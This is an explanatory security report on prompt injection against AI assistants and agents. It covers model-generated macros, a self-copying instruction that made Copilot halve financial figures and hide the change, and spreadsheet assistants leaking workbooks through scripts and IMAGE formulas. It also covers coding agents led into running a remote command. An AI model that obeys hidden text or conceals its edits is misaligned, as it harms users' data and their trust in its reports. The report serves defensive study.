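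Recent tools generally treat the model as a source of untrusted data. *Agent Audit* (2026) marks the model's replies, web requests and the inputs of each function as tainted, then looks for paths from them to `eval`, operating system commands and database queries. If it finds a known safety check on a path, it cuts the warning's confidence score to a fifth but keeps the warning. It analyzes one function at a time, which is simpler, but LLMSmith's longest chain passed through 12 functions, and analyzing only one of them can't show whether an outsider's text reaches it. *TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, also follows model output toward sensitive operations. AgentFuzz instead runs the application and searches for prompts that trigger the flaw.

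*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) argues that the usual list of sinks also needs to change. Tools built for web applications check database queries and redirects. In an agent, text can also do damage when it enters a prompt template or the agent's long-term memory, because the model will read it again later.

Finding a dangerous function is only a small part of finding a vulnerability. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives the example of three tools that contain the same command. In the first, the command uses text supplied through the agent. The second replaces that text with a fixed value before running the command. The third runs the command only if the text is on a list of permitted values. A search for the command would flag all three, though only the first is clearly a problem.

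Cui's own analyzer found 23,866 potentially sensitive operations in 67 agent projects. It traced a path from a relevant input for 41% of them and found signs of a safeguard for 13%. Cui then tried to reproduce attacks on 22 behaviors and confirmed one vulnerability, with another still awaiting disclosure. The other 20 had working safeguards. The 22 weren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for the whole set, but they are a good reason not to treat the number of dangerous functions in a codebase as the number of exploitable ones.

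### Whether a filter can be the main defense

NVIDIA argues that developers should rely on isolating the code and treat filters as a secondary defense. The same article recommends several NVIDIA products, so its conclusion deserves some scrutiny, but other evidence supports it. Liu and colleagues bypassed PandasAI's filter a year before NVIDIA did. They also found that LlamaIndex's fix for one of the flaws they reported failed because of a third-party library, much as PandasAI's filter did.

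Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, implies that no program can correctly decide for every other program whether it will do something harmful when it runs. A filter can still be safe if it rejects every program it can't verify as harmless, but it will then reject some harmless programs too. How many depends on what the application needs to do. A calculator can reject everything except arithmetic without losing any function, but a data analysis tool needs to combine tables, read files and draw charts, and each additional permission makes harmful code harder to filter out.

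An application can block dangerous actions instead of inspecting the code, as a fix to LlamaIndex shows. LlamaIndex passed the model's SQL directly to a SQLite database, where a malicious query could create files on the server. One of the repair agents tested by Ma and colleagues wrote a filter that searched the query for dangerous keywords, but it also rejected harmless queries containing a word such as "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead used a SQLite feature that lets an application refuse particular actions. SQLite applies these restrictions after it has interpreted the query, so the wording no longer matters, and ordinary reading still works.

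Python has no equally reliable switch inside the interpreter, so NVIDIA recommends isolating the whole process. Liu and colleagues cautioned that conventional sandboxes might be too large for lightweight applications and could interfere with the frameworks' intended functions. Isolation can also fail. Auto-GPT, an early agent, ran each piece of code in its own container, and other researchers still found a way out. A sandbox is therefore not a complete solution, but it limits which files and networks the code can reach however the attacker writes it, whereas a filter has to recognize each new way of writing the same attack. For this reason, there is a strong case for making isolation the main defense when the application runs general-purpose Python, but a much weaker one when it needs only a small language such as arithmetic.

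A filter is still worth having. It can stop attackers who copy a published example and don't know how to change it. It can also catch a destructive command that the model writes by mistake, without an attack. A rejected script also gives the operator an early sign that someone may be testing the system. Of the 16 applications where Liu and colleagues achieved code execution, seven needed no special technique, seven required extra effort to make the model cooperate, and only two required disguised code. A simple filter might have stopped some of the easier attacks, at least until the attacker tried again.

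## Macros in documents that a model generates

When an invoice service sends an accountant a spreadsheet containing a macro, Microsoft Office allows or blocks the macro mainly based on where the file came from. This made sense when most harmful macros arrived by email from strangers, but it works less well when an AI agent creates the file on the accountant's own laptop.

### How an Office file stores and starts a macro

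People use macros to automate repetitive work, such as coloring every overdue invoice red, and usually write them in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), Microsoft's programming language for Office. *Detection of Malicious Office Open Documents (OOXML) Using Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a VBA macro can also act outside the document by saving files elsewhere on the disk, contacting websites and running operating system commands. Many malicious macros do little besides download and start a larger program.

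Office stores a macro in the same ZIP archive as the document's text and images. The macro-enabled formats (.docm, .xlsm and .pptm) can hold VBA macros, but the ordinary ones (.docx, .xlsx and .pptx) can't. The older .doc and .xls formats and Excel's binary .xlsb format can also hold macros. Even a .docx file can link to a template that Word loads from another location, and that template may contain macros.

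A macro in a document runs only when the user starts it from a menu or button, or when an event chosen by the macro's author occurs. VBA reserves certain procedure names for such events, and if macros are allowed, Office runs a procedure with one of those names as soon as the document opens or closes. Attackers prefer the opening event because the victim doesn't have to do anything else.

Office has disabled macros by default for many years, so attackers have had to persuade people to turn them on. *Analysis and Correlation of Visual Evidence in Campaigns of Malicious Office Documents* (Casino, Totosis and colleagues, 2021) studied 11,131 malicious files from 16 malware families. In the typical file, the attackers used a picture to claim that a technical error had occurred or that the contents weren't accessible, and that enabling content would fix it. An attacker who got a macro into a generated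 workbook might not need this trick, because a request to enable macros would look normal if the accountant had asked for a workbook with a macro.

### How injected text could become a macro

Suppose the accountant asks an assistant for a workbook with a button that refreshes the monthly totals, and one of the invoices contains hidden instructions. The attack would need four steps to work:

1. The model reads the invoice before or while it produces the macro. If the service requests the macro separately, without any invoice text in the input, the invoice can't influence it.
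2. The model adds the attacker's code to the macro, or chooses a template that already contains it. For the template version, the attacker also has to put a template somewhere the assistant can find it, such as a shared folder.
3. The harness saves the result in a format that can hold macros.
4. Someone opens the file in a desktop version of Office, and the macro runs, either automatically or after that person allows it.

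The third step is harder than it sounds. Any chat assistant can write VBA as text, but the user then has to paste it into Excel's macro editor. Common Python libraries for Excel files can copy macros from an existing workbook but can't build new ones from source code, so reusing a template would be easier for most software. An agent on a computer with Excel installed could try to insert the code through Excel, but Excel blocks this unless someone has changed a security setting.

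Some assistants that edit spreadsheets can't write macros. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* says the add-in opens both .xlsx and .xlsm workbooks but lists macros and VBA among the features the add-in lacks. The add-in can therefore work in a file that already contains a macro, although it isn't meant to write one.

Other assistants create whole files, but these don't have to contain macros either. Edwards (2025) reported in *Claude’s new AI file creation feature ships with deep security risks* that Claude could produce Excel spreadsheets, PowerPoint presentations and other documents, all of which have macro-free formats. An agent with a command shell has fewer limits, because it can use any file-building software on the machine. A company that wants to know whether its own assistant can return macros should test it, because a promise to "create spreadsheets" may cover only macro-free files.

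No public report appears to describe an attack that completes all four steps. The path is an inference from parts that researchers have shown separately. Trend Micro used a Word document with hidden instructions to make ChatGPT run code that extracted the document's contents, but that code ran inside ChatGPT's own service. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, set up a scenario closer to the second step, in which a user attached posts collected from the social network X and asked an assistant to write a program to process them. Text from strangers was therefore in the model's input while it wrote code.

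This attack is technically plausible, but most attackers probably have easier options, such as emailing a malicious document directly. That doesn't depend on a model following instructions or a harness choosing the right format. The generated file would be most useful against a company that rejects macros in files from outsiders but trusts files from its own employees.

### Which files Office blocks

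Macros were a leading way into company networks in early 2022. The security company Expel found that 82% of the pre-ransomware incidents it saw in that period began with either a macro-enabled Word document or a zipped JavaScript file, according to IT Brew's *After some block and forth Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022). That July, Microsoft started blocking macros from the internet by default in the main release of Office for Windows.

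The block relies on the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to browser downloads, email attachments and other files from untrusted places. The label contains a number for the file's "zone", and 3 means the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes what happens when a user opens a marked file. Office first looks for reasons to allow the macro:

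- The file is in a Trusted Location, a folder that the user or company has exempted from these checks.
- A publisher that the computer trusts has digitally signed the macro.
- The company's policy allows macros from the internet.
- The user enabled this file's macros before the new rules arrived.

If none of these applies, Office blocks the macro and shows a "Security Risk" banner with no button to enable it. A user can still remove the mark in the file's Properties window, but a policy may prevent the macro from running anyway.

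Files without the mark get older, weaker protection. Office disables the macro but shows a bar with an "Enable Content" button. One click runs the macro, and Office treats the file as trusted from then on.

The same macro-enabled workbook can therefore be treated quite differently depending on how it reached the laptop. The table applies to unsigned macros on Windows with default settings.

| How the workbook arrives | Mark of the Web | What the user sees | What it takes to run the macro |
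|---|---|---|---|
| Browser download from a web assistant | Yes, internet zone | "Security Risk" banner | Removing the mark in Properties |
| Written to the laptop by a desktop agent | Normally no | Bar with "Enable Content" | One click |
| Synced to a colleague's laptop by OneDrive | No | Bar with "Enable Content" | One click |
| Saved by an agent in a Trusted Location | Makes no difference | No macro warning | Opening the file, if the macro starts on opening |

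Microsoft's documentation doesn't discuss AI agents, so the rows about them are inferences from its general rules. A desktop agent creates the workbook as a new file on the laptop instead of downloading it, and nothing in the rules gives such a file the mark. The malicious invoice may well have had the mark when it arrived by email, but the mark doesn't pass to a workbook that the agent makes from it. A developer could fix this by having the harness attach the mark to anything it builds from outside documents.

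Sharing a file can also remove the stronger protection. Suppose the accountant downloads a marked workbook from a web assistant and puts it in a shared OneDrive folder. Microsoft says that files downloaded by the OneDrive sync program don't have the mark, and neither do files that a user opens from the OneDrive website with "Open in Desktop App". A colleague who opens the workbook in either way would see the "Enable Content" button on a file from someone they know.

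Some companies also list their SharePoint address as a trusted site so that employees can use shared macros. Microsoft said in a Tech Community reply that Office doesn't block macros by default in files from trusted sites, even if the files carry the Mark of the Web. The weaker notification settings apply instead. The default block also doesn't cover Office for Mac, and a file loses the mark if someone copies it to a USB stick formatted with FAT32.

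### Hidden instructions that copied themselves through Copilot

*Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) is the closest demonstration to prompt injection making a model generate a document with a malicious macro, although it used no macros. It showed that instructions hidden in one Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot alter a second document and copy the instructions into it. The copied instructions could then spread to a third document in the same way.

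Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, imagined an employee who downloads a market analysis from a compromised website and uses it as a source for a financial report. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026), the text planted in the analysis contained two instructions for Copilot. The first was to change the report. The second, presented as a requirement for tracking sources and keeping the document readable, was to copy the full instructions into the new file and hide them. Copilot halved every financial figure, added the instructions in white eight-point text, and mentioned neither change to the user.

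Måløy then removed the original document and asked Copilot to draft a second-quarter report from the infected first-quarter one. Copilot halved the figures again and added the instructions to the new draft. The only source was now an ordinary report created inside the company, so an employee would have had little reason to distrust it.

The user may not have to choose the malicious document. In Måløy's test, Copilot searched OneDrive for a quarterly report and found the market analysis outside the folder that held the other sources. Copilot's search feature, Work IQ, still had to identify the document as relevant before including it.

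News reports reasonably called this a worm, since it spreads by copying. Måløy's instructions were English sentences that a language model followed, so the attack isn't a macro virus, which is a program that Office runs and that copies itself into other documents. The Hacker News notes that the attack doesn't execute conventional malware. Opening an infected report does nothing by itself, and each new copy requires someone to draft or edit with Copilot while an infected file is among the sources. Because the attack doesn't use macros, blocking them offers no protection, and an ordinary .docx file can carry it.

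Måløy cites an earlier self-copying prompt, Morris II, which was shown to spread through AI email assistants. Willison (2026) had seen plenty of white-on-white text before, but wrote that Måløy's example was the first he had come across that was designed to copy itself.

Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on March 6, 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on March 31. In early April, Microsoft released a new version of Copilot's editing feature that stopped his original prompt. Within a week he reproduced the attack with a different prompt, which told Copilot to manipulate financial figures. Microsoft's second fix, on July 14, upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. Måløy got the whole chain working with GPT-5.6 the next day, and the attack still worked when he published on July 28. In his disclosure, he withheld the prompts and reported no real attacks.

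According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Microsoft responded that it blocks malicious instructions at several points, and advised customers to be careful with unknown content and review what Copilot produces. This advice is sensible, but it leaves much of the checking to the user. A halved figure can look normal, so a reviewer would have to compare the figures with the original sources to notice the error.

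Måløy argues that adding another model to check for malicious instructions won't solve the problem, because that model also has to process the attacker's text. According to Telepolis' *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie* (2026), he also proposed that generated documents carry a record of their sources and the changes the model made. This would help a company find the other affected files after an infection, though it wouldn't prevent one.

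The demonstration is relevant to macros because it shows that text from an outsider's document can survive in a generated file and reach a colleague who never saw the original. But Copilot copied English text, and nothing in the demonstration suggests that it would have written or attached a macro.

### How often injection changes a generated document

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) measured how often planted instructions change generated business records, which Måløy's demonstration couldn't do. It tested five models on six tasks, including summarizing the hazards of a chemical, checking a supplier's offer and preparing customs data. The source documents were synthetic text files, and for tasks such as procurement the output was a structured record for other software to read. None of the tests involved macros.

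The researchers tried five kinds of instruction, which told the model to:

- ignore part of its original task
- leave out required information
- replace true information with false information
- break the required format
- reveal information that should have stayed out of the record

The researchers hid each instruction in a source document in some trials and added it to the end of the prompt in others. Overall, 1,953 of 3,000 attempts (65.1%) succeeded. Instructions hidden in the source succeeded 57.0% of the time, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who can only supply a document. Instructions at the end of the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time, but an outsider would usually need some other access to put them there.

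The differences between models were much larger. Attacks succeeded in 84% to 90% of trials on three small open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen family, 55.8% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet. Four of the five models were old or small by 2026 standards, so the overall average is a poor estimate of the success rate on current products.

False information was the most effective attack for every task. It succeeded in all of GPT-4o's trials and 45% of Claude's, although Claude almost never obeyed an instruction to ignore its task or break the format. The researchers suggest that a request to correct a figure looks like normal work, so it is harder to recognize as an attack than an order to ignore earlier instructions. A malicious macro disguised as a routine part of a template might succeed for the same reason, but the study didn't test that.

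The numbers also warrant some caution because the researchers counted a success when a program found certain telltale text in the output. In one trial, Claude reported an attempt in a document to change a price to $0.01 and said it had used the real price instead. A text search could count that warning as a successful attack. In another trial, Claude flagged a confidential reference number as suspicious but leaked it by repeating it in the warning.

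The paper also contains inconsistencies. It reports 3,000 trials, but three versions of every instruction, across all the tasks, documents, models and insertion methods, would give 4,500. It calls the Claude model "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" in one place and "Claude Sonnet 5" in another. The large gap between the small models and Claude is probably real, but the exact percentages are less certain.

### Keeping macros out of generated files

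The simplest defense is to return only formats that can't hold macros. The invoice service can deliver almost any table or chart as an .xlsx file, and an ordinary formula can often replace a button that refreshes totals. The service should enforce this restriction in its own software rather than in the prompt.

It's also safer if the model doesn't build the file. The model can return the supplier, amount and due date as separate values, and the developer's code can check them and place them in a fixed, macro-free template. The model then can't choose a different template or format. If customers need a macro, the developer can write it once, review it and use the same version in every file.

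Fixed code would stop the generated-macro attack at the third step, but it wouldn't stop the model from supplying a false amount. For this reason, Watson and colleagues recommend comparing generated records with several sources. The code must also store the model's values as plain text or numbers, since a value that Excel interprets as a formula can cause other problems.

Once a computer lists a publisher as trusted, Office runs every macro that is validly signed with that publisher's certificate. If a company automatically signed whatever its assistant produced, it would sign injected macros too. Companies should sign only macros that a person has reviewed.

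A service can also scan each file before delivering it. If the service never needs macros, the scanner only has to unpack each file and reject any that contains a macro, links to an outside template, or can't be inspected because it is encrypted. This is much easier than deciding whether a particular macro is malicious. Casino and colleagues point out that scanners that read only a macro's source code can miss an attack, because Office also stores a compiled version and can run it after an attacker has destroyed the source.

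Where customers do need macros, the scanner has to judge what the code does. In the 2025 study of malicious Office documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet examined files for signs of malware and achieved an F1 score of 0.929. F1 combines the share of malicious files a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. Each check cost about $0.19. The researchers present the tool as a supplement to antivirus software, which seems right, especially since a file can contain text meant to mislead the model that examines it.

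A policy that blocks macros from the internet won't block macros in an unmarked file from a desktop agent, so the recipient's company also needs a policy for other macros. Microsoft recommends disabling all macros without notification for employees who don't use them, and allowing only macros signed by a trusted publisher for everyone else. The colleague who opens the workbook from OneDrive would then have no "Enable Content" button to click. These central policies require the enterprise version of Microsoft 365 Apps, so a small company using the business version would have to change the settings on each computer.

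## Scripts and formulas inserted by spreadsheet assistants

Disabling macros has little effect on assistants that don't write macros. Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Google Sheets and similar products run in a sidebar beside an open workbook. When the user types a request, the assistant reads the cells and edits the workbook directly, so a company has no finished file to scan before someone opens it.

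An attacker only has to get text into a cell that the assistant will read. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* lists many ways this could happen, including data copied from websites, templates from vendors, emails that software turns into rows, and exports from customer databases with fields that outsiders can fill in. PromptArmor sells companies a service that monitors the AI products they use, so it has a commercial reason to make the danger look large. But it also published the three demonstrations described below, and all three vendors changed their products in response.

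### What the assistant can write

The simplest thing an assistant can write is a value, such as a number or text. An injection could falsify it, but no code runs and no data leaves the workbook.

A formula can also leak data, because some spreadsheet functions contact web addresses. The IMAGE function, for example, fetches a picture from an address and displays it in the cell. An attacker can use it much like the image address in the Google Drive demonstration that Schneier discussed. Hidden text makes the assistant insert an IMAGE formula whose address ends with a summary of the confidential figures. When the spreadsheet program requests the picture, it sends that summary to the attacker's server.

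Import functions can also bring text into the spreadsheet. Google's *Learn more about Import functions* explains that three of them check for updates every hour while the document is open. An injected import formula could therefore keep contacting the attacker's server, which could return new instructions for the assistant to read later. A HYPERLINK formula is less dangerous because it sends nothing until the user clicks the link.

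Scripts can do more than formulas. Google Apps Script is a programming language for automating Sheets, Gmail and other Google services, and its programs run on Google's servers. Office Scripts is Microsoft's equivalent for Excel. Microsoft (2020) explained that Office Scripts, unlike VBA macros, can access only the workbook and not the computer. Microsoft also warns that an Office Script can call outside services and may expose sensitive data to them.

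This table ranks what an assistant might write, from least to most dangerous. Not every assistant can write all of these.

| What the assistant writes | What an attacker could do | Is it code execution? |
|---|---|---|
| A number or text | Change figures or payment details | No |
| A link formula | Receive data if the user clicks | No |
| An image or import formula | Receive data automatically | No |
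| An Office Script | Read, change and send out the workbook's contents | Yes, within the workbook |
| A Google Apps Script program | Use any Google data or service the user has authorized for it | Yes, within those permissions |
| A formula that starts a program or calls outside code | Run code on the user's computer | Yes, if Excel allows it |

The last row covers a small group of functions that Anthropic's *Use Claude in Excel* labels "command execution" or "code execution". They are among the functions that make Claude ask for confirmation. One is DDE (Dynamic Data Exchange), an old Windows feature that lets Excel communicate with another program and sometimes start it. Several of the listed functions belong to the macro language Excel had before VBA and don't work in ordinary cells. None of PromptArmor's three demonstrations used this group, so the evidence for formulas shows data theft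 rather than program execution.

A data leak can be as serious as code execution. In March 2026 Microsoft fixed CVE-2026-26144, a flaw in how Excel handled web content. According to Zero Day Initiative's *The March 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), an attacker could use it to make Excel's Copilot agent send data out without the user clicking anything. Microsoft classed the flaw as information disclosure, but Sophos' *March Patch Tuesday visits 15 product families* (2026) lists it among the eight flaws rated critical that month. Nobody had reported attacks using it when the fix came out.

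### ChatGPT for Google Sheets

The most serious of the three demonstrations involved a script. OpenAI released ChatGPT for Google Sheets as a beta on April 22, 2026, and made it generally available on May 5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026). PromptArmor reported the vulnerability three days later. The extension had more than 185,000 downloads when PromptArmor published its findings.

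PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes a user who is working on a company's internal financial model and imports a sheet of outside data. The sheet contains instructions hidden in white text. When the user asks ChatGPT to help integrate the data into the model, ChatGPT follows the instructions and runs a script that the attacker controls.

The script sent the financial model to the attacker's server. It then searched the stolen data for links to other spreadsheets, found one to a budgeting workbook, and copied that workbook too. It repeated this until it had taken 12 workbooks, although the user had asked for help with only one. The user couldn't have interrupted it from the sidebar, because ChatGPT's "stop" button didn't stop a script that was already running.

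PromptArmor calls the user's request benign, but a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News noticed that the user told ChatGPT to "follow the step-by-step workflow in the comp sheet". That is a natural request when a sheet comes with directions, and the user couldn't see the white text. Still, it gave the imported sheet more authority than a request to compare two tables would have. PromptArmor doesn't report how often the attack worked or whether it tried other wordings.

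A user who turns off the extension's "Apply edits automatically" setting expects ChatGPT to ask before changing the workbook, but the attack succeeded with the setting off. PromptArmor doesn't explain why. A likely reason, suggested in the same Hacker News discussion, is that copying data to a server doesn't edit the sheet, so a check designed for edits might not apply. This can't be the whole explanation, because PromptArmor says the attacker's scripts could make edits too.

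Google's own permission system didn't stop the attack either. Google's *Authorization scopes for Editor add-ons* explains that users see a list of the permissions an add-on requests when they first run it. Google also scans a script's code to determine which permissions it needs, and asks the user again if a change to the code adds new services. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the attacker's script used permissions the user had already granted to the ChatGPT extension, so to Google it was part of a product the user had approved.

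Those permissions must have covered more than the open workbook, because the script also took the other 11. Google offers permissions that apply only to the current document and requires published add-ons to use the narrowest permissions possible. A permission limited to the open spreadsheet would probably have kept the theft to one workbook, but users might have lost features that work across several files.

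The attacker could also use the script to deceive the user. In one version, the script covered the ChatGPT sidebar with a copy controlled by the attacker. The copy could edit the sheet like the real sidebar while recording the user's requests, and it could prompt the user to "reconnect" other apps or enter their OpenAI password. In another version, the script opened a fake login page in a pop-up window. A user deceived by either could lose access to accounts unrelated to the spreadsheet.

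PromptArmor emailed OpenAI on May 8, 2026, and received an automated reply the same day. It followed up on May 12 and May 18 but heard nothing more. Its timeline lists May 25 as the date of public disclosure.

OpenAI responded in a Hacker News comment by someone who identified himself as Max from OpenAI's security team. He wrote that the company's disclosure process had missed the report, and that OpenAI had now removed the model's ability to generate Apps Script code. He also said OpenAI was reconsidering how it isolates the product and would review similar functions elsewhere. The comment appears to be the only public statement of this change. The product's help page, *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, mentions neither Apps Script nor prompt injection.

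PromptArmor writes that ChatGPT ran an "external" script, while OpenAI removed the ability to *generate* scripts. Both descriptions would be accurate if the model wrote a short Apps Script program that loaded the rest from the attacker's server, but neither company has published that detail.

This case counts as code execution because the attacker chose what the script did. Apps Script runs on Google's servers, so the attacker didn't take over the user's laptop. But if a company keeps its finances in Google Sheets, access to the workbooks may be what the attacker wanted.

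### Claude for Excel and Ramp Sheets

Anthropic's Claude for Excel leaked data through a formula rather than a script. PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes a test from November 2025, when the assistant was in private beta. A user copied industry growth figures into a workbook that contained a confidential financial model. Blue text on a blue background stated that an image-generating tool was available and that Claude should use it if the user asked for a visualization. When the user asked for one, Claude summarized the financial model and prepared an IMAGE formula that would send the summary to the attacker.

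Claude asked for permission first, but the request was labeled "Add visualization" and showed only that Claude wanted to set a range of cells. It didn't include the formula or the attacker's address. The user had just asked for a visualization, so there was no obvious reason to refuse. After the user approved it, the attacker's server received revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins, and Excel displayed a white one-pixel image.

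In some trials Claude accidentally removed the evidence. It checked the cell before the image had loaded, concluded that the formula had failed, and replaced it with an ordinary chart. The formula had already sent the data out, and the user would have seen the kind of chart they had requested.

Anthropic improved the warning before the public beta. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes the new version, a red notice that appears when a formula could contact an outside address and shows the full formula. When PromptArmor retested the product, the notice didn't always appear, and it didn't make every character in a formula visible. Anthropic had also introduced a new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted the injection much better, but the attack still worked on the older Sonnet 4.5, which remained available.

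The AI assistant in Ramp Sheets, an online spreadsheet from the corporate card and expense software company Ramp, could insert formulas without the user's approval. PromptArmor hid instructions in white text in an imported data set and asked the assistant to compare the data with a financial model. The assistant inserted an IMAGE formula containing confidential figures, and the spreadsheet sent them to the attacker's server.

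PromptArmor reported the issue to Ramp on February 19, 2026, and followed up twice. Ramp replied on March 14 that the report had arrived while it was changing disclosure programs, and said two days later that it had resolved the issue. PromptArmor doesn't describe the fix, so it isn't clear whether Ramp added an approval step, blocked certain formulas or did something else.

### Whether the old macro controls still apply

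PromptArmor argues that the controls companies adopted against macros "do not apply because the dangerous content is just text". It names four:

- the Mark of the Web
- the Trust Center, where Office keeps its security settings
- Information Rights Management (IRM), which limits what people can do with a protected document
- policies that allow only signed macros

A sentence in a cell that steers the model isn't a macro, so no macro policy will remove it. But the sentence can't contact a server or copy a workbook by itself. The assistant must first produce a formula or script, which the spreadsheet program must then run. Software can block the formula or script before it runs, without understanding the sentence that caused it.

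Two of the four controls can do this in Excel. Microsoft says that IRM can prevent Office Scripts from making external calls if an administrator disables the document's copy permission. The Trust Center has settings for content that contacts the internet, including "Linked Data Types", which includes IMAGE. PromptArmor recommends that administrators restrict Linked Data Types for everyone in the organization, which is hard to reconcile with its later claim that the Trust Center doesn't apply.

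PromptArmor is right about signed-macro policies. They apply to VBA, which Claude for Excel doesn't write, so such a policy would have no macro to check.

Excel can warn users before a workbook connects to the internet, but the warning didn't appear in the Claude demonstration because the workbook didn't carry the Mark of the Web. The user had created it on their own computer and pasted the data in. Excel also omits the warning for workbooks and folders that the user has marked as trusted. Because the check depends on where the workbook came from, it can miss a stranger's text pasted into a local one. A macro in an unmarked file from a desktop agent avoids the origin check in the same way.

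The argument fits the ChatGPT case worst. The white text manipulated the model's output, but an attacker's script then stole the 12 workbooks, and a script is code by any ordinary definition. The four controls are Microsoft's and wouldn't have protected Google Sheets, though Google has its own controls.

PromptArmor also writes that these attacks have a wider "blast radius" than macros, because anyone who can edit a cell can plant the text. More people can start such an attack, but each one usually does less damage than a macro, because an IMAGE formula can only send out what the assistant puts in it, while a VBA macro, according to Microsoft, has full access to the user's desktop.

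### Comparing the repairs

OpenAI's removal of Apps Script generation is the strongest known fix for the attack it addresses. If the extension can't produce or run a script, it doesn't matter how persuasive the hidden text is or whether the user reads a warning. Users lose a useful feature, though many who want help with a budget will never need a script.

OpenAI claimed in its comment that the removal "should eliminate the risk" to users of the extension. This seems too strong, because ChatGPT still edits formulas, and the Claude and Ramp demonstrations needed only a formula. OpenAI didn't mention there how the extension handles formulas that contact outside addresses.

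Google Sheets provides some protection. When someone first adds an IMAGE or import formula to a sheet, Google displays a banner and blocks these functions until an editor clicks "Allow access". But Google asks only once per sheet, and the editor can't withdraw permission without restoring an earlier version. If an accountant allowed access last year to import exchange rates, Google wouldn't ask again about a malicious formula added today.

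Showing the full formula keeps the feature and gives the user a fair chance to notice an unfamiliar address. This is much better than showing "Add visualization", but it works only if the notice appears every time and the user reads it. PromptArmor suspected that a language model decided when to display Anthropic's notice, which would explain why it sometimes didn't appear. Ordinary software could make that decision more reliably by checking each formula for a fixed list of functions, and it could also display any hidden characters. A model that resists more injections also helps, but some may still succeed.

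Anthropic doesn't treat the confirmation as sufficient. It also tells users to work only with trusted spreadsheets and to avoid downloaded templates, vendor files and data imports, which rules out much of what an accountant would want the product for. PromptArmor's advice is somewhat easier to follow. It recommends keeping untrusted data out of any workbook that holds sensitive data and turning off the assistant's web search.

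Restricting where spreadsheets can send data works even if the assistant has already inserted a harmful formula or script. Google's *Allow only certain external connections for Apps Script and Sheets* describes a setting that lets administrators permit up to 1,000 addresses and block the rest. It covers both Apps Script and Sheets functions, so one rule could have stopped the ChatGPT script from sending workbooks to the attacker's server and could stop a formula from doing the same. Administrators can first check which addresses their employees have used in the past six months.

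By default, Google lets scripts and functions contact any address, and the setting that limits them to a list of approved addresses is available only in certain paid editions. If the company's list includes a large site where anyone can receive data, an attacker may be able to use that site too. Google's description covers requests made by scripts and functions but doesn't mention web pages displayed in a sidebar, so the fake ChatGPT sidebar might need a separate defense.

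Microsoft says administrators can block external calls from Office Scripts with a firewall or turn off Office Scripts entirely. The firewall covers only connections that pass through the company's network, which may exclude those of an employee working from home. External calls also normally fail when a script runs through Power Automate, Microsoft's service for automating tasks.

A company that uses Google Sheets should probably start with the list of permitted addresses, because it covers formulas and scripts from every assistant its employees install. The company would still need to check the figures, since an assistant can write a false bank account number into a cell without contacting any address.

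## Agents that run commands

A coding agent usually has a command shell, which can start almost any program on the user's computer, while a spreadsheet assistant can use only the features its developer has connected to the workbook. An attacker who can steer a coding agent therefore doesn't need a macro, a formula or a flawed library to run code. Users allow shell access because the agent needs it to install software and test what it has written. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot all have this access.

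### One turn of the loop

Suppose a developer downloads a project from GitHub and asks an agent to get it running. One turn goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the request, the list of tools and any standing instructions it finds in the project folder.
2. The model asks to read the project's setup notes, and the harness returns them.
3. The model requests a shell command, perhaps to install the libraries that the notes mention.
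4. The harness checks whether the command needs approval and then runs it. The command normally has the developer's own rights, so it can read private files, use saved passwords and contact the network.
5. The harness adds the command's output, including any error message, to the model's input, and the model chooses its next step.

An attacker's text can enter in steps 1, 2 and 5. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for such entry points in eight widely used coding agents. They withheld the agents' names while vendors dealt with their reports. The table below is based on their findings, except for the last row, which comes from the Mozilla demonstration described in the next part.

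| Where the text is | When the model receives it | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| A rule file with standing instructions | With every request | A project or rule file that the developer copies |
| The names of files and folders | With every request in three agents, after a tool call in five | One file in the project, perhaps inside an included library |
| The contents of a file | When the developer views it in three agents, when the agent reads it in five | The same |
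| A web page or GitHub issue | When the agent fetches it | A public page or issue |
| The description of an outside tool | Once the developer has connected the tool | A tool that the developer installs |
| Command output or an error message | After the command finishes | Code or data that the command uses |

Rule files are especially useful to an attacker. Developers write them to tell the agent which coding style to follow, and many copy them from public collections. All eight agents read rule files from the project folder, and seven did so without notifying the developer. A developer could also check the contents of every file and still miss an instruction in a file name.

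### Harmful commands and harmless-looking scripts

In the most direct injection, the attacker states the action they want. For example, a rule file might contain an instruction to find the project's access keys and send them to a server. The harmful action is then visible in the command, so the model may refuse it, the harness may block it, or a developer who reads the approval request may notice it.

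An attacker can instead lead the agent to an ordinary-looking setup script that does the harm. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated this on Claude Code in June 2026 for 0DIN, Mozilla's research network for AI security flaws. The developer asked Claude Code only to get a newly downloaded project running. The attack depended on three parts of the project:

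- setup notes with two routine steps, installing the software and initializing it
- a Python package that stopped with an error until someone initialized it, and gave the initialization command in the error message
- a setup script that looked up a value on the internet and ran that value as a command

Claude Code installed the package, tried to use it, got the error and ran the command in the error message. The script fetched the attacker's command, which opened a connection that let the attacker control the computer with the developer's permissions. The developer saw only two lines on the screen, one announcing the setup and one confirming that the environment was ready.

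Reading the repository couldn't reveal that command because the script fetched it, only while running, from an internet record that the attacker controlled. The attacker could also replace the command at any time without changing a file in the repository, so a clean review wouldn't show that the script was safe to run later.

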